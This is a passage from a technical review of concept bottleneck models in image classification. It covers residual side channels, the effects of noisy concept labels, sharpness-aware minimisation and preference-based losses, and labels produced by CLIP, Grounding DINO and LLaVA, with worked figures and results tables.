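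new μ_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (η′_c − μ_c).

If the person corrects only some, the same rule updates the remaining concepts and the residual units together.

The earlier example of the missed bone spur can illustrate this with invented numbers. The spur logit has mean −1 and variance 2. One residual unit tends to be on when the encoder has missed a spur, and its logit has mean 1, variance 1, and a covariance of −1 with the spur logit. The radiologist's correction raises the spur logit by 3, from −1 to 2. The residual mean then changes by (−1/2) × 3 = −1.5, from 1 to −0.5, and the corresponding probability falls from 73% to 38%. The residual variance also falls, from 1 to 1 − (−1)²/2 = 0.5. Correcting the spur therefore removes much of the unit's compensation for the missed spur, which would remain if the residual were fixed.

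Training includes the task loss after correcting every concept, computed with the updated residual. The standard model has 20 residual units. With the reduced sets of bird and animal concepts, accuracies before any correction were:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
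| Residual stochastic, without corrected-concept loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic, with corrected-concept loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The residual recovers nearly all the accuracy that the hard bottlenecks lose. However, the ordinary network is a fairly weak baseline, since its last hidden layer was kept about as narrow as the bottleneck. With the complete concept sets, the gains over earlier bottlenecks were at most a couple of points. Concept AUC hardly differed between models.

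Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%, whereas a linear classifier given only their true values reaches 84.9%. The model therefore combines the corrected concepts with information from the residual. With only a few corrections, it did better than the concept embedding model.

The corrected-concept loss mattered most when the residual was large. With 500 residual units and no such loss, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy. With the loss, models with 20 and 500 units responded about equally well to corrections.

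The conditioning's own contribution is less clear. None of the reported comparisons keeps the corrected-concept loss while holding the residual fixed, so the good response to corrections might come mostly from the loss, which also works in ordinary hybrid bottlenecks. Marcou and colleagues also note that concepts and residuals can vary together across images through their means while Σ_rc stays small for each image. In that case, a correction barely changes the residual.

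### When such a model is still concept-based

A model with a side channel can fall anywhere between a bottleneck and an ordinary network that reports concepts as a by-product. Higher accuracy after concepts are corrected does not show where a model falls in this range, as the bird example with random concepts showed. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore examines how models respond to both right and wrong concept values, since a model that bypasses its concepts should react less to either. If the concept set is complete, accuracy should fall to about chance when the concepts are random. An incomplete set has no such fixed target, because the residual is meant to carry information that the concepts lack.

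Switching off the side channel is a more useful test, and it can be applied to one prediction at a time. If the grade for a knee stays the same without z, the named findings are enough to produce it, and the radiologist can read them as the model's reasons. If the grade changes, it depends on something nobody has named. A model can reasonably be called concept-based if its predictions stay the same without z for most inputs and go wrong when it is given wrong concepts. A model that only improves when people correct it is better described as a correctable network, and the published results for the residual stochastic bottleneck so far support only that description.

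## Experiments that corrupt the concept labels

Researchers can also keep every concept but make some of the labels wrong, unlike in the experiments that withheld concepts or added side channels, which left the remaining labels unchanged. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each yes-or-no concept label independently with probability γ and trained bottleneck models on the corrupted labels. On average, a fifth of the labels are wrong at γ = 0.2, and at γ = 0.5 the labels would be random.

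They used the bird dataset with its 112 class-level concepts and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Their main models had a linear label predictor f and independent training, so both the encoder and f learned from the corrupted labels. The results, averaged over three random seeds, were:

| Measure | Birds, γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | Animals, γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 |
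|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |
| Concept accuracy | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Concept alignment score | 84.3% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 68.5% |

On the bird dataset, 40% label noise lowers concept accuracy by 11 points, from 96.5% to 85.4%, and task accuracy by 70 points. With 112 concepts, that drop in concept accuracy means about 16 mistakes per photograph instead of about 4. An encoder that predicted that every concept was absent would be about as accurate as the one trained on the noisy labels.

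The corrupted labels affected the animal models less, possibly because the animal dataset has about 750 photographs per class and the bird dataset only about 60. More photographs make it easier for the encoder to average out the errors.

### Wrong concepts and wrong answers

Park and colleagues also corrupted the target labels by replacing the species with a different one chosen at random. Concept noise alone lowered task accuracy almost as much as both kinds of noise together, while target noise alone lowered it far less. They point out that a linear f has too little capacity to memorise wrong species labels. In independent training, target noise also can't affect the encoder, because the encoder never uses the species labels.

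If people know the rule that connects concepts to answers, they can keep target noise out of f as well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares models on artificial number boards, with up to 30% of the training labels flipped. The bottleneck that used the known rule as its label predictor had the highest accuracy, above both an ordinary network and a bottleneck that learned its label predictor.

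Concept noise also limits what corrections can achieve. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted bird concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds. At γ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this figure fell to 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. Replacing every concept removes the encoder's influence, so these figures measure f alone. At γ = 0.4, f with perfect concepts is less accurate than the clean model without corrections.

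The weights of f show some of the damage. For Le Conte's sparrow, the five most influential concepts stayed in roughly the same order at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.4, they lost much of their weight and irrelevant concepts gained some. Mistaken corrections also did more harm to models trained on noisy labels than to the clean model, which tolerated a few of them.

### What a random flip does to the ideal encoder

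Let p be the probability that a concept is present, given the image. After random flips, the probability that the recorded label is "yes" is

p̃ = (1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p) = γ + (1 − 2γ)p.

As long as γ is below one half, p̃ is above one half exactly when p is. An encoder with unlimited data that rounds its scores at one half would therefore make the same yes-or-no predictions as it would with uncorrupted labels. But the scores move closer to one half. At γ = 0.4, true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.598 and 0.402.

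With limited data, small margins are easy to get wrong. Estimating p to a given precision takes at least 1/(1 − 2γ)² times as many flipped labels as clean ones, which is about 2.8 times at γ = 0.2 and 25 times at γ = 0.4. This is consistent with the bird results, where accuracy drops by about 24 points as noise rises from 0 to 20% and by 46 points as it rises from 20% to 40%.

An independently trained f would have trouble even with a perfect encoder, because it learned from 0s and 1s but receives values closer to 0.5. Sequential training lets f learn from the encoder's own scores. At γ = 0.2, it reached 59.3% on the birds, compared with 50.4% for independent training.

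The threshold argument assumes that "yes" and "no" labels count equally in the loss, but Park and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in giving the rarer "yes" labels more weight. If a "yes" counts w times as much as a "no", the ideal score is above one half when p̃ is above 1/(1 + w). A concept that is present in 10% of images would normally get w = 9, for a threshold of 0.1. At γ = 0.2, even a concept that is certainly absent has p̃ = 0.2, so with this weight the ideal encoder would predict "yes" for every image. Computing the weight from the corrupted labels avoids the problem, because 26% of them are "yes", which raises the threshold to 0.26.

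### Why rare concepts suffer most

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a concept and γ is 0.2. On average, 40 of those 50 images keep their "yes" label, and 190 of the other 950 get a false "yes". Only 40 of the 230 "yes" labels are then true, or 17%. At γ = 0.4, 30 of 410 are true, or 7%. Some of the bird concepts are this rare. For a concept present in half of the images, 80% of the "yes" labels would still be true at γ = 0.2.

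In Park and colleagues' experiments, the damage was indeed very uneven. For a given species, they called a concept "susceptible" if noise lowered its accuracy by more than the average over all 112 concepts. About 23% of concepts met this definition. Some concepts will always be worse than average, so the share itself says little, but the gap between the two groups is striking:

| Concept accuracy, birds | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 |
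|---|---|---|
| Susceptible concepts | 66.5% | 39.6% |
| All other concepts | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Mostly the same concepts were susceptible to noise across different random seeds, so which labels happened to be flipped does not explain their susceptibility. Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are semantically ambiguous, and they also note that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn.

Ambiguity alone would not produce an accuracy of 39.6%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The encoder probably predicts too often that a concept is absent. It would then miss many of the concepts a species has, while being right about nearly all the ones it lacks. This would also explain why task accuracy falls so far, because the concepts a species has are often the ones that identify it. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in f were all susceptible.

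### Joint training saves the answers, not the concepts

The collapse to 4% is a result about separately trained models. In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with the other training schemes:

| Training | Task accuracy, γ = 0.2 | Concept accuracy, γ = 0.2 | Task accuracy, γ = 0.4 | Concept accuracy, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.4% | 91.6% | 4.0% | 85.4% |
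| Sequential | 59.3% | 91.6% | 6.1% | 85.4% |
| Joint | 69.2% | 78.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

At γ = 0.4, the joint model identifies half of the birds correctly, but only 57.3% of its yes-or-no concept values are right. On the animals, its task accuracy is still 81.7%, with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. Someone who compared models only on task accuracy would choose joint training for noisy labels and get a model whose explanations are close to useless.

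Label noise weakens the concept loss even when λ is fixed. For a concept with p = 0.99 and clean labels, moving the score from 0.99 to 0.01 adds about 4.5 nats to the expected concept loss. At γ = 0.4, the equivalent move, from 0.598 to 0.402, adds only 0.08 nats. The task loss can then push scores across the threshold with almost no increase in the concept loss. A larger λ would raise the penalty again, but it would also amplify the effect of random label errors.

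Label noise can lower concept accuracy even without joint training. Park and colleagues trained four later architectures on the noisy bird labels. At γ = 0.4, concept accuracy was 60.0% for concept embedding models, 62.1% for stochastic bottlenecks, 60.0% for the autoregressive bottleneck of Havasi and colleagues, and 85.7% for an energy-based model, which scores how well an image, its concepts and its class fit together. The autoregressive model used independent training, so the task loss cannot have affected its concept predictions.

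Memorisation is a plausible cause of the drop in concept accuracy. At noise levels of 20%, 30% and 40%, the concept embedding model's concept accuracy was 79.2%, 69.8% and 60.0%, almost exactly the share of labels that were still correct. A network that copied the recorded labels of the most similar training photograph, errors included, would show the same pattern. Park and colleagues trained all four architectures for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, but stopped their main runs early once the validation loss no longer improved. Long training alone can't be the cause, because the energy-based model kept most of its concept accuracy.

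Changing the image network did not prevent the collapse under independent training either. At γ = 0.4, task accuracy on the birds was 0.9% with a ResNet-18 and 1.7% with a vision transformer. Replacing the linear f with a two-layer network made the results slightly worse at every noise level.

### Training for flat minima

To reduce the damage, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little:

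minimise over w the maximum of L(w + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. For a simplified encoder with two linear layers, Park and colleagues showed that a close variant of SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large final weights. The penalty grows with the prediction error, so labels that fit badly, many of which are wrong, are less likely to dominate training.

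On the bird dataset, SAM raised task accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% without noise, from 50.4% to 54.2% at γ = 0.2, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at γ = 0.4. The last gain is smaller than the variation between seeds. The largest gain came with clean labels, so SAM looks more like a general improvement to training than a remedy for noise. However, at both noise levels it raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts by about four points and hardly changed accuracy on the others.

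The benefit of SAM depended heavily on the set-up. With a vision transformer at γ = 0.2, task accuracy rose from 31.1% to 47.3%. For joint models on the bird data, the average gain was 0.8 points. With a ResNet-18 at γ = 0.4, accuracy fell from 0.9% to 0.5%. Under noise, SAM gave clearly higher concept accuracy than label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy, two common remedies for label noise. But at γ = 0.3 its task accuracy was no better than that of symmetric cross-entropy (26.6% against 27.0%).

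### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

A person who will correct only a few concepts should start with the ones that noise has damaged most. Park and colleagues found that correcting a single highly susceptible concept could raise task accuracy by around 10 points at γ = 0.2 or 0.3. But identifying susceptible concepts requires a second model trained on clean labels, which people with noisy data don't have, so they instead ranked concepts by the entropy of the predicted probability, which is highest at 0.5. Among susceptible concepts, the more uncertain ones tended to have lost more accuracy, but there was no such relation among the other concepts.

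| Birds, task accuracy | No corrections | Ten random | Ten most uncertain | Ten most uncertain, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| γ = 0.2 | 50.4% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| γ = 0.4 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

At γ = 0.2, ten well-chosen corrections bring the noisy model above the uncorrected clean model and within five or six points of a clean model that gets the same help. At γ = 0.4, both remedies and ten corrections together recover almost nothing, giving 12.4%.

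Uncertainty is also a weaker guide when there is more noise. A probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. Flips at γ = 0.2 turn that 0.99 into 0.794 (0.73 bits), and flips at γ = 0.4 turn it into 0.598 (0.97 bits), so even an ideal encoder would give clear and doubtful concepts nearly the same entropy. Even better choices could not improve the model much, because f reaches only 53.1% when every concept is right.

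If someone later discovers which training labels were wrong, correcting those labels is better than correcting predictions one at a time. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids retraining the model by estimating how the corrected labels would have changed the encoder and the label predictor, but people must find the errors first.

### Treating labels as preferences

Another option is to change the concept loss. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers of which one is preferred. Here the preferred item is the recorded concept label c, and the other is a value c′ sampled from the encoder's prediction. Training therefore assumes only that the recorded label is better than the encoder's guess,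 not that it is correct.

The derivation starts from an unknown reward r(x, c) for how well a concept value fits an image. The probability that c is preferred to c′ is σ(r(x, c) − r(x, c′)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The encoder π should earn a high reward without moving far from a prior π₀, and the best such encoder is

π(c | x) = π₀(c | x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(x),

where β controls the pull of the prior and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

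r(x, c) = β log(π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for c and c′, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the preference probability leaves a loss that contains only the encoder and the prior:

−log σ(β log(π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)) − β log(π(c′ | x)/π₀(c′ | x))).

Penaloza and colleagues set β = 1 and used a uniform prior in most experiments. For a single yes-or-no concept, let q be the probability the encoder gives the recorded label. If the random draw matches the label, the two terms cancel, the loss is the constant ln 2, and the encoder doesn't change. If the draw differs, the loss is −log q, the same as cross-entropy. A draw differs with probability 1 − q, so the average size of the gradient on the concept's logit is (1 − q)², compared with 1 − q for cross-entropy.

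The push from any label, including a wrong one, is therefore smaller. When the encoder is undecided (q = 0.5), the push is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that noise moves the gradient no further from its noise-free value under their loss than under cross-entropy.

The theorem concerns only the absolute size of the gradient, and multiplying cross-entropy by 0.01 would satisfy it too. What matters more is how hard wrong labels push compared with right ones. Suppose the encoder gives 0.9 to the true value. Under cross-entropy a wrong label pushes with 0.9 and a right one with 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Under the preference loss the pushes are 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. If a share γ of the labels is wrong, the pushes balance when the score s for the true value satisfies

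(1 − γ)(1 − s)² = γs², or s/(1 − s) = √((1 − γ)/γ).

At γ = 0.4, this gives a score of 0.55, while cross-entropy gives 0.60. The ideal decision is still correct, but its margin is even narrower.

So the theorem does not explain why the method works as well as it does. One possible explanation is that the concept gradient shrinks quickly as a score approaches its recorded label, which makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual errors. Another is that weaker concept gradients give the task loss more influence in joint training. The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

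### How well the preference loss works

Penaloza and colleagues trained joint models and measured concepts by AUC, so their concept results can't be compared with Park and colleagues' accuracies. Without added noise, the new loss raised a bottleneck's task accuracy on the bird dataset from 75.3% to 80.0% and its concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.952. When up to 40% of concept labels were randomly flipped, bottlenecks trained with the new loss lost the least task accuracy of the models they compared, and usually kept more of their concept AUC than models trained with cross-entropy.

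They also tried errors that look more like human ones. In one test, the chance of a flip depended on how certain the original annotator had been, from 10% for the most certain judgements to 40% for the least. Species accuracy was 73.3% with cross-entropy and 79.3% with the preference loss, and concept AUC was 0.876 and 0.913. In another, they altered labels within a group of related concepts, as when someone records a red wing as brown:

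| Groups altered, birds | Species accuracy, cross-entropy | Species accuracy, preference loss | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The preference loss protects species accuracy from corrupted concept labels much better than it protects concept predictions. With 40% of the groups altered, species accuracy stays within two points of its noise-free value, but concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695 (chance is 0.5).

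For this reason, robust task accuracy is weak evidence of concept fidelity. *CI-CBM* (2026), which presents a bottleneck model that learns new classes over time, reports that adding random noise to the model's concept scores during training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 68.8% to 67.9%, even when the noise was as strong as the signal. The concepts might have been preserved equally well, or the model might have learned to classify without them.

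In several cases the preference loss did not help. On the celebrity photographs of CelebA, where the six concepts are an incomplete set, it lowered concept AUC from 0.873 to 0.857 without any added noise. It also lowered the concept AUC of concept embedding models on the clean bird labels, from 0.946 to 0.931. On the animals with 40% of the groups altered, a bottleneck's task accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.8% with cross-entropy. (The concept AUC in that test is reported as 0.889, up from 0.845 at 30% noise. A rise with more noise is odd, so the figure may be a mistake.)

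Corrections still worked at moderate noise but were less effective at 40% noise. On the animal data, corrections helped probabilistic bottlenecks more at every noise level, although these models' predictions before correction were much worse.

### What random flips cannot show about human error

Annotators' errors are correlated across concepts. When a bird's wing is hidden, for example, every label about the wing is doubtful. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues attribute the disagreement between class-level and per-image labels to hidden body parts, majority voting, and errors by the single annotator of each image. So Park and colleagues added random errors to labels that they call clean but that already contained errors of this kind.

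Park and colleagues did test some structured noise. When they corrupted labels within groups of related concepts, or flipped neighbouring concepts in the list together, concept accuracy at γ = 0.4 was slightly lower than with independent flips, but the overall pattern was similar. In another test, they corrupted concept labels only for images whose species label was wrong. They report that uncertain concepts still tended to be the susceptible ones, but they do not report how far task or concept accuracy fell.

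Random errors in class-level labels are unusually easy to repair because all photographs of a species had the same labels before the flips. With about 30 training photographs per species, a new majority vote within each species would restore the original value more than 99.9% of the time at γ = 0.2, and about 86% of the time at γ = 0.4. Majority voting would not correct a mistake that most annotators make.

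Consistent mistakes can also change the ideal prediction, which random flips cannot do at rates below 50%. Suppose radiologists overlook 60% of small bone spurs and never record one that isn't there. If 5% of knees have a small spur, only 3% of the labels are wrong. But a knee with a small spur is labeled "yes" only 40% of the time, so even an encoder with unlimited data would give it a score of 0.4 and round that to "no". An encoder that never reports a small spur would match 98% of test labels from the same radiologists.

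## Training with few human labels or with labels made by other models

Concept labels are expensive, and many datasets have them for few or no examples. A designer can copy the few human labels to similar examples, or have another model produce labels. Either way, the network learns from some wrong labels. Unlike the randomly flipped labels that Park and colleagues tested, these errors tend to recur on similar photographs, so adding more photographs doesn't average them out.

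### Fewer examples or fewer labels

The sequential bottleneck of Koh and colleagues matched the standard network with about 25% of the knee X-rays, but there was no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird images. On the bird images, the joint and standard models were the most accurate at every dataset size, and the joint model was slightly ahead when data were scarce.

In that experiment, Koh and colleagues removed whole examples, and every X-ray they kept still had all ten concept labels. The result therefore concerns how many X-rays are needed, not how many labels each one needs. They suggested that hospitals might willingly label more concepts per X-ray in order to need fewer X-rays, because adding a new patient may require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add a few annotations cheaply.

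Sawada and Nakamura removed some concepts altogether, which is a different test from the semi-supervised setting. In that setting, every concept has a name and some labelled examples, but most images have only a task label.

### Copying labels from similar images

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained concept embedding models on images of which only some had concept labels. For each image without concept labels, they used an image encoder to find the labelled images with the most similar features. The image's pseudo-label for each concept is the average of these neighbours' labels, weighted by inverse distance. If three neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If only the first and third have a black wing, the pseudo-label for "black wing" is 0.71.

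Hu and colleagues found that these pseudo-labels gave acceptable accuracy, but that the concept predictions often relied on irrelevant parts of the image. They therefore added a second estimate. The network compares each concept's vector with the image features at every position, which produces a heatmap of similarities. It averages the heatmap and treats the concept as present if the average exceeds a threshold. The full loss is

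L_Y + λ₁ · concept loss + λ₂ · CE(pseudo-labels from neighbours, pseudo-labels from heatmaps).

The task loss L_Y covers all images, the concept loss covers only the labelled ones, and the last term makes the two kinds of pseudo-label agree on the rest.

This term probably does little for grounding by itself, because an average over the heatmap is the same whether the high similarities for "curved beak" fall on the beak or on the feet. The published evidence for better grounding is a set of example saliency maps that look sensible, without a measure of how often they are correct.

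The accuracies were as follows, with concept accuracy first and task accuracy second:

| Dataset | One labelled image per class | 10% labelled | 20% labelled | Ordinary embedding model, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 89.0% / 66.7% | 90.9% / 67.7% | 92.1% / 70.1% | 96.4% / 79.8% |
| Animals | 85.1% / 89.0% | 96.5% / 89.8% | 96.8% / 90.4% | 95.9% / 87.0% |
| White blood cells | 91.5% / 99.1% | 94.0% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 99.7% | 95.3% / 99.7% |
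| Skin lesions | 66.6% / 66.8% | 73.7% / 70.1% | 76.5% / 74.6% | 77.2% / 75.9% |

A model trained with 10% of the labels loses about four points of task accuracy on average across the four datasets, but it loses twelve on the bird dataset.

The results on skin lesions are the most convincing, because the concept labels describe individual images and the model comes within about a point of full supervision with a fifth of them. The animal attributes and the usual bird labels describe whole classes. Since the class of every training image is known, one could fill in every missing label by copying it from a single labelled photograph of the same class. The results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work with a real shortage of labels.

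The concept accuracies on the bird images are also less impressive than they look, because a model that always answers "no" already gets about 90%, or 80% according to *Concepts Worth Having*.

Hu and colleagues' model beat all the baselines on concept accuracy but not on task accuracy, although they write that it outperforms them all. On the bird dataset, a bottleneck with no human concept labels reached 74.3% task accuracy, more than their model did with a fifth of the labels. On the animal dataset with 10% labelled, a plain bottleneck trained on the neighbours' pseudo-labels reached 91.0%, against 89.8% for their model.

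Hu and colleagues also trained the model with one kind of pseudo-label removed at a time. Without the heatmaps, concept accuracy at 10% fell from 73.7% to 56.1% on the skin lesions and from 90.9% to 80.6% on the birds. Without the neighbours, it fell to 70.1% on the lesions but did not fall on the birds (91.0%). The heatmaps evidently contribute most of the gain, although Hu and colleagues describe both parts as indispensable.

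### When only some entries are missing

An image may also have labels for some concepts and not for others. The simplest remedy is to drop the missing entries from the loss:

Σⱼ mⱼ Lⱼ(ĉⱼ, cⱼ),

where mⱼ is 1 if concept j has a label for this image and 0 if it doesn't. If the program then averages over all images, the supervision weight λ shrinks with the share of labels. With a tenth of the labels, the concept term is about a tenth as large, and a designer who leaves λ unchanged has in effect cut the weight tenfold. Dividing by the number of labels instead avoids this, although each label then counts for more and the network may memorise it.

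*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) saves work by labeling only a subset of the data for each concept. A model looks at a grid of 25 images and marks which of them show the concept. Each label records the concept as present, absent or not checked. The subset includes images from across the classes so that a concept does not become tied to a few classes.

### How image-text models supply labels

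Without human labels, designers can get labels from a pretrained image-text model, usually CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into vectors, and a high cosine similarity between them indicates that the phrase fits the image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline step by step.

A program first asks a language model for concepts, meaning features that help to recognise each class, and then filters the replies. The filters miss some bad concepts, and published lists for the bird photographs include "a loud, harsh cry", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond.

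The next step is to score every training image for every concept. The label-free bottleneck, introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues in 2023, uses the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept's description as the score. The concept encoder learns to reproduce these similarities, and a sparse linear label predictor then learns to compute the class from the encoder's outputs.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description and draws boxes around them. VLG-CBM discards poor matches and trains the encoder on a yes-or-no label for each concept, using ordinary cross-entropy. It can also crop the boxed regions and use them as extra training images, so that the encoder relies less on the background. Of the two designs, only VLG-CBM has any information about where a concept is in the image.

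Yes-or-no labels are also easier to correct than similarity scores. A person can change a wrong "yes" to "no", but has no clear value to replace a similarity of 0.25 with, because the score isn't a probability and no particular value means "absent".

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) omits the encoder and passes the CLIP similarities straight to a linear layer, so CLIP has to run on every new image. Some recent designs reverse the order of the steps. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), for example, first selects unnamed patterns found by a sparse autoencoder and then names them.

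Concept lists from language models tend to be long. For the birds, the label-free bottleneck used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM used 723, and *Language in a Bottle* used at least 2,000, compared with the 112 that Koh and colleagues kept. When Debole and colleagues restricted all three designs to those 112 concepts, the designs were less accurate than in their original papers. A longer list may let more information about the class through, whatever the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues saw this effect with random concepts, where accuracy rose as they added more.

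### How accurate the machine labels are

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with human ones on three datasets. They gave every annotating model the same concept names that the human labels use, so a bad concept list can't explain the errors. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts such as "red floor", CelebA has 39 concepts for photographs of faces, and the birds have their 112. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images. Measured against the human labels, precision and recall were:

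| Annotating model | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels are worst on the simplest images. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial scenes are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on, since words like "red" and "sphere" surely appeared in the training data. CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used human labels from part of the test set to set a threshold for each concept.

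The high scores on the birds call for some caution because the prompt for LLaVA includes the name of the image's class, a practice that Debole and colleagues took from *VLG-CBM*. A model that knows the species may be able to answer many questions about class-level labels without using the photograph. High agreement with the labels would then show knowledge of birds more than an ability to see wings and beaks.

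None of the three annotating models is recent. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might do better, but left them out because bottleneck designers rarely use them due to their cost. The table fairly represents the labels in published bottlenecks, but it doesn't show what the best current models could achieve.

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested CLIP on concepts defined by experts and found that it tends to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. A mostly yellow bird, for example, gets a high score for "yellow wing" even if its wings are black. A classifier trained on CLIP's scores for 312 bird concepts named the species correctly 75.8% of the time, although concept accuracy was 24.4%. For 85 animal attributes, classification accuracy was 90.1% and concept accuracy was 49.0%.

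A concept accuracy of 24.4% is far worse than answering "no" every time. The figure probably depends on how the researchers converted similarities into yes-or-no answers, so it isn't comparable with concept accuracies elsewhere. The colour error is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a failure rate that doesn't require a threshold, the share of cases in which images without a concept get a higher average CLIP score than images with it. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study that replaced CLIP's scores with the true concept values. The classifier, which had been trained on the scores, did worse with the true values, which suggests that it was using scores for concepts irrelevant to the class.

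### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the machine labels and compared them with a bottleneck trained on human labels, with five runs of each. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in the artificial scenes, predict the recorded gender for the faces, and name the species of the birds. They measured task F1, concept AUC, and leakage, and used the oracle impurity score and a disentanglement score to measure how far concepts are mixed up with one another. The disentanglement score is 1 if each learned concept helps predict only one true concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.

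Their new leakage score first ranks the concepts from least to most relevant, based on how strongly each concept's true values correlate with the answer. One linear classifier learns to predict the answer from the true values of the first few concepts, and another learns to predict it from the network's values for the same concepts. If the network's values for "pale skin" and "blurry" predict gender much better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about gender. The procedure repeats this comparison as it adds concepts one at a time, averages the gaps where the network's values predict better, and rescales the result so that the maximum is 1.

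The table also lists concept AUCs for the same designs, taken from *Concepts Worth Having*, a later preprint by several of the same researchers.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | Task F1 | Concept AUC, journal | Concept AUC, preprint | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
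| Faces | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Faces | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The journal's AUCs look more like areas under a precision-recall curve than areas under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, as the paper calls them. Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5, so an average of 0.25 over 112 concepts would mean that the network tends to rank images without a concept above images with it, which is hardly plausible. For a precision-recall curve, guessing gives the share of positive labels, here between 14% and 22%. This explanation is a conjecture, but the preprint's figures are more plausible. In the preprint, the machine-labelled concepts look less bad,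 though still much worse than the human-labelled ones in every case except VLG-CBM on the birds.

In both sets of figures, task accuracy does not reliably indicate concept quality. The label-free bottleneck detects the red pill almost as well as the human-labelled one, although its concepts are far worse. On the faces, both machine-labelled designs predict the answer better than the human-labelled bottleneck.

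The leakage column is less clear. Human labels did not prevent leakage. On the faces, the human-labelled bottleneck leaked about as much as *Language in a Bottle* (0.41 and 0.42). VLG-CBM has a low score on the shapes mainly because its concepts carry so little information about the answer, a case Debole and colleagues warn about. On the birds, the true class-level labels already determine the species, so a network's scores can rarely predict it better and the gaps are bound to be small.

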